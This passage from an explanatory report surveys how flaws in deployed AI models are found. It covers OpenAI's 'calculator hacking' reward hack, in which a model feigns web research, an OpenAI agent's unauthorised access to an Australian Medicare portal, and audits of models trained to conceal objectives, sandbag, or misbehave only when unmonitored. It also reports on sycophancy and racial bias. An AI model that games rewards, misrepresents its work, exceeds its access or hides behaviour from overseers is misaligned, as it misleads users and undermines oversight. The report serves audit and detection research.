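OpenAI says the simulation can't reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a flaw at that rate would occur about 13,000 times a day.

Williams and colleagues also had to leave out many conversations, including temporary chats, conversations with attached files, traffic from business accounts and other companies' apps, and chats from people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A flaw that occurs only when users attach long contracts would not appear in the sample, however many conversations they replayed. People may choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects such as health, where some of the most harmful flaws could occur.

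The new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation, so a habit that builds up over 50 exchanges, or one that appears when users adapt to the new model, may not show up. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, but they were estimating misbehaviour that a grader could identify in a single reply.

### Calculator hacking

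Users helped to expose GPT-5.1's tendency to mention goblins, but they were far less likely to notice that it sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

Suppose a user asks how much a city's population has grown, and the model appears to consult the web before replying. The user would reasonably assume that it had looked something up. If the model had only used the browser to subtract one number from another, the arithmetic might be correct, but the answer would look better researched than it was. The user couldn't discover this behavior from the answer alone. They would have to see exactly what the model had sent to the browser and find it suspicious.

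Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in these releases. Many people must have encountered it, so the delay in discovering a flaw like this comes almost entirely from how hard it is to notice and verify.

Developers, however, can read the model's tool use and its reasoning. OpenAI reported the habit in research published in December 2025, the month after GPT-5.1 came out, so it recognised the flaw within weeks, about as quickly as it noticed the goblins. A flaw that users can hardly see can still be found quickly with enough search effort.

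Williams and colleagues say that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release if they had run it then. Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. They also already knew about the problem when they ran the audit. A better test would be whether the audit, run before a release, finds a problem that nobody had noticed by other means.

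Discovery didn't eliminate the habit. Its rate rose from 11 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 35 in GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI was tracking it by then. The pre-release checks for GPT-5.4 listed it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The simulation described earlier badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do it, so a developer can know exactly what a flaw looks like and still fail to predict its return.

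Outsiders might have been able to find calculator hacking too. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the conversations were at least 18 months older than the model. Overall, estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic in the analysis by Williams and colleagues.

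Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. Calculator hacking was one of the six, so its close match may have been partly luck. Outside researchers also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error grew only slightly, but errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader, like a user, saw only a confident answer.

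### Actions that nobody reads as they happen

With calculator hacking, a person at least read the final answer. A model working as an agent may take hundreds of steps, such as running commands and editing files, before anyone looks at the result. A user who checks only the finished work won't see a harmful step, and some agents work on internal tests that have no user.

Replaying an agent's work is difficult because the files and websites may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent. At first, a model that had to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to random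 guessing, when the imitator could consult the original record, the code and past tool results. Even with a realistic replay, a person or program still has to check what the agent did.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on an internal test gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the access to 19 June and reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. Both that article and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* give 10 September as the date OpenAI e-mailed the responsible government agency. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to recognise what its agent had done, and at least 29 more to tell the government.

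## Experiments on whether people can recognise a flaw

Unlike transcripts, experiments can measure how often people notice a mistake, because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong. In some experiments, people judge a mixture of right and wrong answers, which helps to estimate s, the earlier formula's term for the chance of noticing. In others, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model and investigators try to identify it, which tests search effort.

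### Whether wrong answers look wrong

Apple lets developers build apps around a small language model that runs on the user's device, often with nothing checking the model's answers before the user sees them. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) asked this model factual questions and had it rate its confidence out of 100, counting a rating of at least 80 as confident. The average rating was 98.8, so nearly every wrong answer was confident, and 68% of the model's factual answers were both confident and wrong. The model also made up confident answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist.

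Pandey and colleagues claim that users cannot detect these errors. To test this, they took 3,019 confident short answers, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features that a reader could see, including length, readability and hedging. They trained a program to tell right answers from wrong ones using only those features. Given one right and one wrong answer, the program would pick the right one about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

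However, no people took part in this test, and the features describe an answer's style, not its content. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Canberra" look equally confident, but anyone who knows the capital can tell which is wrong. The audit therefore shows that style gives users almost no warning of an error, so they have to know the answer or look it up, but it doesn't show how many would. Pandey and colleagues also say that the Apple model's errors are harder to detect than those of three similar models, but their own score for one of the three, Gemma, is slightly lower.

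They then looked for an easily obtained signal that an app could use to flag errors. As before, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Trivia questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging relative to checking in its written reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Confidence and hedging combined | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Length of the answer | 0.51 | 0.68 |
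| Agreement among five answers to the same question | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Answer length helped only with maths, perhaps because the model writes more when a problem is hard. Asking each question five times worked much better. The app withheld an answer when the five attempts disagreed too much, which cut confidently invented answers on a set of false-premise questions from 75% to 3%. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 43% to 83%, but the app then answered only 28% of them.

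A user could also ask the same question five times, but has little reason to when the first answer looks fine. Repetition also can't expose an error that the model makes every time, and a faulty update might well cause that kind of error.

### How many errors people catch

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people short puzzles designed to tempt them into a wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. They rejected about 20% of the wrong answers, although they could have worked out the puzzles themselves.

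Some of the people who got puzzles wrong after faulty advice would have got them wrong anyway. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, to about 31% according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, so people without a chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt", which is also a fair description of Apple's model.

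In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 participants use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The instructions never mentioned errors, to avoid making participants more watchful. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week. Participants noticed a specific problem in 40–50% of the faulty recommendations and named it in 30–38%, depending on the condition. Yet 143 of the 180 had said that they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI.

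For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These participants felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the recommendations, and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. For example, if it had asked who would install the lock and then respected their choice, they were less likely to object that the installation would miss the deadline. A feature that makes a product more pleasant can therefore lower s for flaws unrelated to that feature.

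Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot in which 21 people each saw one recommendation that broke a requirement and one that misreported a source. Six people spotted the broken requirement, but only one spotted the factual error. Participants could find the broken requirement by rereading the instructions, but they had to open the source to find the factual error. This is good evidence that verifiability matters, because the same people judged both kinds of error, though with so few participants the gap could still be due to chance. Because so few people caught the factual errors, Zheng and colleagues left them out of the main experiment, so the detection rates from that experiment apply only to the kind that is easier to spot.

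Friedman, Wang and colleagues (*Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, 2026) asked 24 professionals whether each of 15 GPT-5 answers was correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. Participants had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong answer of medium length, compared with 25% for a short one and 31% for a long one. But there were only two or three wrong answers of each length, so the difference may come from the particular questions.

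Expertise doesn't guarantee that people catch many more flaws. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of false positives and 40% of false negatives, which suggests that people find it harder to notice what an AI has left out. They seldom acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

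| Task | Who judged | How to catch the error | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation that misreports a source | 21 people | Open the source | 5% |
| Reasoning puzzle | 359 people | Work out the answer | 20% |
| Recommendation that breaks a requirement (pilot) | 21 people | Reread the instructions | 29% |
| Recommendation that breaks a requirement (main experiment) | 180 people | Reread the instructions | 40–50% |
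| GPT-5's answer to a reasoning question | 24 professionals | Compare the conclusion with the reasoning | 25–54% |
| AI assessment of a teaching video | Experts | Compare the assessment with the video | 44% |

These rates are worrying for someone who relies on a single answer, but they are high enough for a large population of users to report a common flaw quickly. Suppose a flaw affects one in a hundred of 100 million daily conversations, 5% of the people who meet it notice, and one in a hundred of those reports it. The developer would still get 500 reports a day, the first within about three minutes on average. Ordinary inattention therefore can't keep a common flaw hidden for months on its own. If a common flaw does stay hidden that long, either s is far lower than in these experiments or the developer can't tell the reports from background complaints.

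### When people prefer the faulty answer

A user can also read an answer carefully and like it because of the flaw. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied flattery in advice about personal conflicts. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, the community had judged that the writer behaved badly. In 51% of these cases, on average, 11 language models responded that the writer was not at fault.

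Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

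| Effect of the flattering version, compared with the other | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Willingness to use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

Participants called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the other model, so apparently many of them mistook agreement for impartiality.

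The experiment with real conflicts is limited because it compared flattery with criticism. The other model had instructions to find fault, so some people may have preferred the flattering one only because they disliked unfair criticism. Cheng and colleagues also asked for conflicts in which it was unclear who was to blame, so the flattering model may sometimes have been right. The experiment with imagined disputes is better evidence on this point, because independent readers had already judged the writer to be in the wrong. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, and neither checked whether anyone apologised.

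Users rarely report a flaw like flattery because it lowers both s and r. No fact settles whether a user should apologise to their sister, for example, and a user who sees only one reply can't compare it with a more critical one. Even a user who suspects flattery may not want to complain about it. The sister might well object, but she hasn't seen the conversation. Satisfied users also give good ratings, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

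Cheng and colleagues detected the models' flattery by comparing their answers with people's across thousands of questions. When asked for general advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers suggest that users might like flattery less once they can see it, but they didn't test this.

### Errors that anyone could look up

Invented legal citations are much easier to check than flattery. A lawyer can search for a case in a legal database and find within minutes that it doesn't exist. Yet lawyers and people representing themselves keep submitting such citations to courts.

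Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about material that an AI made up. The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. It had 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The list therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

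This growth could mean that more people are relying on invented cases, that courts are catching more of them, or that Charlotin is hearing about more decisions. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But a judge who starts checking new filings has little reason to recheck old ones, so better detection may still explain part of the increase.

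With some exceptions, the list includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so these entries are all errors that somebody eventually checked. Charlotin points out that the full number of fake citations must be larger, and nobody knows by how much. The list also doesn't show how many filings used AI without a problem, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

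Courts are unusually good at catching false citations because the opposing lawyer can gain by exposing them. An invented study in a school essay or a company report is just as easy to look up, but its readers rarely have the same motive. How easily people can check an answer limits how high s can be, and their motive for checking determines how close s gets to that limit.

Lawyers have had public warning of this flaw, invented case citations, since 2023, when the New York case Mata v. Avianca became famous. Willison (2025) recalls assuming at the time that the story would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, and now calls that assumption naive. Even after a flaw is discovered, someone still has to check each answer for it.

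### Hunting for a planted flaw

Professional investigators may know in advance that a model has a flaw, which gives them an advantage over ordinary users. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal this objective. They challenged four teams to identify the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team cannot repeat the test once it knows the objective.

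The kind of access investigators have to a model can matter as well as their skill. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game from 2025, in which investigators had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Sending prompts and reading the replies was not enough to identify them.

To make such games repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that keeps no memory between investigations. They made 56 models by planting 14 behaviours in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and listed ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the agent did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

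With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because the models showed these in ordinary replies. An investigator can therefore find flattery easily, even though a satisfied user would find it hard to report. Unlike such a user, the agent had no personal conflict for the model to flatter it about, and it was looking for odd behaviour rather than judging whether the advice was good.

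Other behaviours appeared only in certain situations, and the agent's success with them varied widely:

| Planted behaviour | When it appears | Runs that found it by chat alone | Runs that found it with an added tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding information to protect animals | A user might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Deferring to users | The user is wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | The conversation turns to specific AI laws | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
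| Giving only positive feedback | The user is an Anthropic researcher | Few | 14 or 15 of 16 |

A context-specific flaw can be easy to find. The agent nearly always found the concern for animals by chatting, probably because questions about food, pets or pests are easy to think of. The possibility that a model might treat Anthropic's staff differently from everyone else is much less obvious. How easily an investigator finds such a flaw depends on how easily they can guess the context, which may have little to do with how many users are in it.

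The agent discovered the favouritism using a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote users who claimed to work for Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea to compare how the model treated staff from different AI companies. For the first two behaviours in the table, the agent was instead given summaries of earlier test conversations. The summaries helped it find the deference but distracted it from the concern for animals, because it explored less on its own.

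The agent sometimes misidentified a flaw even when it had good evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this directly, but the agent often mistook it for sycophancy.

The 14 behaviours differ in many ways at once, so these results can't isolate the effect of context. The comparison between training methods is cleaner, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour by every method. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. How a model was trained can therefore more than double an investigator's chance of finding the same flaw.

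### The flaw that nobody had planted

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a flaw in their own models by accident. Some models didn't stop at the end of a reply and went on to write the user's next message. When the researchers checked 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for anything they hadn't planted, they found this flaw in about a fifth.

They traced it to a mistake in one of the training methods. On average, about 11% of the examples used a user's message where the model's reply should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The flaw was common and easy to see, but they identified it only in a later check, after the agent had run thousands of investigations aimed at something else.

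### Flaws that resist prompting

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the replies. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers also trained five similar models without the misbehaviour. They then tried ten ways of getting each model to reveal the misbehaviour, with 100 replies per attempt, and the flawed models showed signs of it no more often than the clean ones.

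Kane and colleagues therefore tried measuring how easily a model learns the bad behaviour. They trained each model on blatant examples of it, changing only a small, random share of the model's parameters. A model that already misbehaved in some hidden context picked up the behaviour more readily than one that didn't. An auditor using this method has to guess the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it.

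The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but the researchers didn't see this on their ordinary test prompts. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable parameters, the behaviour reached 64% of its level without that limit. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which an earlier large search had failed to draw out of the model. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit, so it is unclear how much time it would save.

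They also found that a planted flaw may barely show in a model's behaviour. Of the 13 AuditBench models they screened, only seven clearly showed their intended behaviour. The screened models were built on a smaller model than the one in the main AuditBench results, where every model showed its intended behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Still, an investigator may fail to find a planted flaw because it is too weak.

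### What changes when nobody expects a flaw

Participants in these experiments had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users have. Friedman and colleagues asked people whether each answer was correct, and nearly half of the answers were wrong. In AuditBench, the agent knew from its instructions that every model had something to find. Even Zheng and colleagues, who avoided mentioning errors, put errors in two of every three recommendations and promised a small bonus for careful answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe on a busy evening has no such encouragement and will probably catch fewer errors.

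Real users care more about their own flat than about an imaginary one, and they know things about their lives that no experimenter could put in a set of instructions. For an error about something the user knows well, s could therefore be higher than in the laboratory.

The share of faulty answers also affects how far a developer can trust users' objections. Suppose users object to 44% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, as the experts in *EduPanel* did. If half of all answers are wrong, about 81% of the objections will be justified. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, only about 4% will be.

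## Audits that find statistical and context-specific flaws

Users' objections seldom reveal statistical flaws, so researchers usually look for them with a matched-prompt audit, in which they change one detail of a request and check whether the answers change too.

### How a matched-prompt audit works

The auditor writes a request, such as a job application for the model to screen, and makes a copy that differs in one feature, such as the applicant's name. The auditor gives the model both versions, repeats this with many applications and names, counts how often each version succeeds, and tests whether chance could explain the gap. If nothing else in the requests differs, a consistent gap must come from the feature that changed.

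In the early 2000s, economists sent matched résumés to American companies, and those with distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same kind of test to 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real job adverts, they wrote four pairs of applicants, with the two in each pair identical except for their names. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

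GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names. The last row of this table gives the actual counts, and the other rows give the average counts expected from smaller tests at the same rates.

| Pairs compared | Pairs with different decisions | Only the White-named applicant advances | Only the Black-named applicant advances |
|---|---|---|---|
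| 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 40 | 18 |
| 24,024 | 1,396 | 953 | 443 |

Only the pairs with different decisions contribute to the gap. If the model ignored names, these pairs would split about evenly, but they split 953 to 443. Still, a recruiter who tried 20 pairs would have about a 30% chance of seeing no difference in decisions, and nearly a third of the differences favour the Black-named applicant. By the standard sample-size calculation, an auditor would need almost 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. A real applicant doesn't see even one pair, because she learns only whether she got an interview under her own name.

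Auditors also need to know how often a model changes its answer when the request stays the same. Gao and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the model to pick its most likely word every time. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an experiment in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the decision involved caution over controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race altered 10% of these controlled-drug decisions, the effect could be smaller than the model's ordinary inconsistency. Young and Matthews also recommend testing several names for each group, since a model may react to a particular name rather than to the group it suggests.

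### Prejudice triggered by dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) varied the writer's dialect, a less obvious feature to vary than a name. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, the writer says of bad dreams that "they be feelin too real" or "they feel too real". The researchers showed the tweets to 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities the models gave to various words about the writer. They also ran the tests on unpaired tweets in the two dialects and combined the results.

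The models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. They linked it least to occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist, which require a degree, and most to occupations such as cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

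When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models' strongest associations were all positive, but their strongest associations with African American English were all negative. A tester who only asked directly would therefore have missed the prejudice. Training with human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about African Americans more favourable but had no clear effect on the prejudice against the dialect. The researchers argue that developers remove overt racism because everyone knows to look for it, and that few people know to look for the covert kind.

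*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The preprint appeared about nine months after that version, and *Nature* published the final paper on 28 August 2024, 14 months after it. GPT-2, the oldest model in the study, had been public for about five years. These intervals include the research itself, so somebody must have suspected the flaw earlier. Linguists had been comparing listeners' reactions to the same speaker in different languages since 1960. In the 1990s, researchers had one man phone landlords in three dialects, and in mostly White areas he got fewer appointments when he used African American or Chicano English. The delay was therefore probably due more to nobody applying this idea to language models than to the difficulty of the test.

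The pairs may not be perfectly matched, however. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that the tweets' translators were allowed to change vocabulary and formality, so some of the gap could be a reaction to informal writing. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard English could not fully explain their results. Any fault in the pairs also carries over to later audits that reuse them.

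In one of those audits, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models, all newer than the preprint, rated the tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the models rated each tweet separately, they generally gave the standard English version better scores, though many of the differences were small. When they rated both versions together, most of the differences grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. Other versions of Llama, one of the three models, did not consistently show this increase.

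An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias than an audit of single applications would suggest. The result also shows that models from 2024 still had the prejudice after it was discovered, but it doesn't show that the leading models of 2026 have it. Such audits often use open models because they need the probabilities a model assigns to words, which Hofmann and colleagues could not always get from GPT-4.

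In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the 13 models released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. The audit included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence that bias about names has changed over time, and one-word answers may not reflect how a real screening product works. But the results are consistent with developers correcting the biases they test for, since people have used names to test employers for bias for more than 20 years. The results also suggest that some developers overcorrected.

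### Insecure code for politically sensitive customers

The same method can find context-specific flaws if the auditor varies the setting instead of the person. The security company CrowdStrike did this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese developer. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added a few words to the model's instructions about who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. These words were irrelevant to the tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under each of 121 combinations, producing 30,250 answers per model. Another language model then scored the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, judged against a human reviewer.

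DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though 43% is closer. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

In a follow-up test, the model built a website for a Uyghur community with a working sign-up form, a database and an administration panel. The site looked complete, so a customer would struggle to notice that it had no real login check and that anyone could open the panel and read the members' details. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, they found some flaws but none as severe.

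CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it benefits from alarming results, and its main figure of 27.2% is less certain than it looks. Each combination produced 250 answers, so 68 were vulnerable, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but among 121 combinations, about six should pass the usual 5% test even if the words had no effect. CrowdStrike doesn't describe correcting for this. It also doesn't describe hiding the trigger words from the model that scored the code, so they might have affected the scores too.

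Other results make chance a less likely explanation. The worst effects involved subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, as the researchers had expected. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. In some of these cases it planned the code in detail in its written reasoning, then refused in one line. The refusals are much stronger evidence of political influence than the change in code quality, and a user would notice them at once. Because the model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat both tests.

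DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) described the experiment on 17 September, about eight months later, and CrowdStrike published its full account on 20 November, ten months after the release. The researchers admit that political biases were fairly "easy to anticipate and thus prove". The auditor had to guess the context first, as with the behaviours researchers planted in AuditBench. A flaw in a context that is harder to anticipate, such as worse code for dental clinics, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

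### Small groups and rare combinations

Some context-specific flaws affect the same people every day, but those people are too few or too easily ignored for the developer to notice the problem. Others appear only in a combination of details that hardly anyone encounters twice, such as control software for a Tibetan power station.

Some flaws constantly affect speakers of a non-standard dialect. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), over 30 million people speak African American English, so a flaw affecting the dialect could reach a large group. The study found that six open models preferred to continue text in standard English even when all the preceding text was in African American English. Double negatives, such as "ain't nobody", triggered this most strongly. A user who asks for help with a song lyric and gets it back in standard English can probably see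 the change, but a developer may not consider it a fault because they expect a model to write standard English.

People in such groups may recognise a flaw easily when asked. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes an earlier study in which native speakers of ten varieties of English judged replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The speakers found replies to less privileged varieties, including Nigerian English, more stereotyping and condescending than replies to standard ones. GPT-4 understood the varieties better than GPT-3.5, but stereotyping was 18 percentage points higher in its replies. An auditor can learn a lot about flaws like this by recruiting a few dozen speakers, but ordinary complaint channels may miss them if those speakers seldom use them.

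Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, including Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken language that many people dismiss as broken English. They asked the models to describe the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. In the tenant test, the models were about 20% more likely on average to choose a given negative adjective for Pidgin than for the same sentence in standard American English. In the neighbour test, they were 135% more likely to choose "foreign". The models chose fewer negative adjectives for Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, than for American English, so they were not simply reacting to Nigerian writers.

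This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it first appears. Pidgin also made the models about 41% more likely to call a tenant "reliable", compared with 11% for "unreliable". In the roommate test, it raised the likelihood of "loud" and "quiet" by nearly the same amount. The models were much worse at predicting Pidgin than standard English, so some of the effect may be confusion. The average differences were only modestly larger than those from a meaningless change, such as whether the writer liked red or blue. A language model wrote the Pidgin sentences, although two native speakers checked them. Still, the study suggests that the models handle Pidgin poorly, which could harm its speakers even without a consistent stereotype.

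Asking users works badly for rare combinations because nobody sees any one of them often enough to recognise a pattern. The goblin habit was easier to trace because its context, the Nerdy personality, was a single setting that OpenAI had recorded. An auditor who doesn't know the context has to search for it, and each further list of possible details multiplies the number of combinations. CrowdStrike's lists of 25 organisations or settings and nine political contexts, counting "none" in each, allow 225 combinations. A third list of 20 details would raise that to 4,500, and testing them all with the same tasks and repetitions would take more than a million answers.

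### Patterns that appear by chance

An auditor who tests enough names, dialects and topics will find some differences that are due to chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a method, JANUS, for deciding which differences to report. JANUS starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, the auditor compares the model's error rate on questions that have it with the rate on those that don't.

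The auditor then makes decoys by randomly shuffling each property's yes and no labels among the questions. Each decoy has as many yes labels as the property it came from, but the labels no longer describe the questions, so any difference in error rates is due to chance. Suppose there are 40 real properties and 200 decoys, and ten of the decoys, or 5%, show a difference of at least 15 percentage points. About two of the 40 real properties should then reach 15 points by chance. If eight real properties reach it, roughly a quarter of them are probably false findings. Now suppose only one decoy and four real properties reach 20 points. The expected number of false findings is then 1/200 of 40, or 0.2, which is 5% of the four.

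JANUS uses the lowest cut-off at which this estimate is 10% or less. Every property that passes gets a second test on questions the auditor had set aside. The difference must point in the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

Repantis and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with three sets of questions. They wrote one set about linked tables and made some of its questions harder by requiring more lookups. The other two sets came from the public tests MuSiQue and LongBench v2.

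| | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Patterns confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of reporting a false pattern when no real one exists | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of confirming a real 15-point difference | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

The model got 65% of the questions with long chains of lookups wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. Five of the six confirmed patterns involved these long chains, so they amount to one finding. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables.

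A false lead can look convincing, as the LongBench questions show. In a separate analysis of 34 properties, 20 showed a difference of at least ten points in the first half of the data, so an auditor who stopped there could have published 20 patterns. Only one difference was larger than nearly all the decoys, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on the questions set aside.

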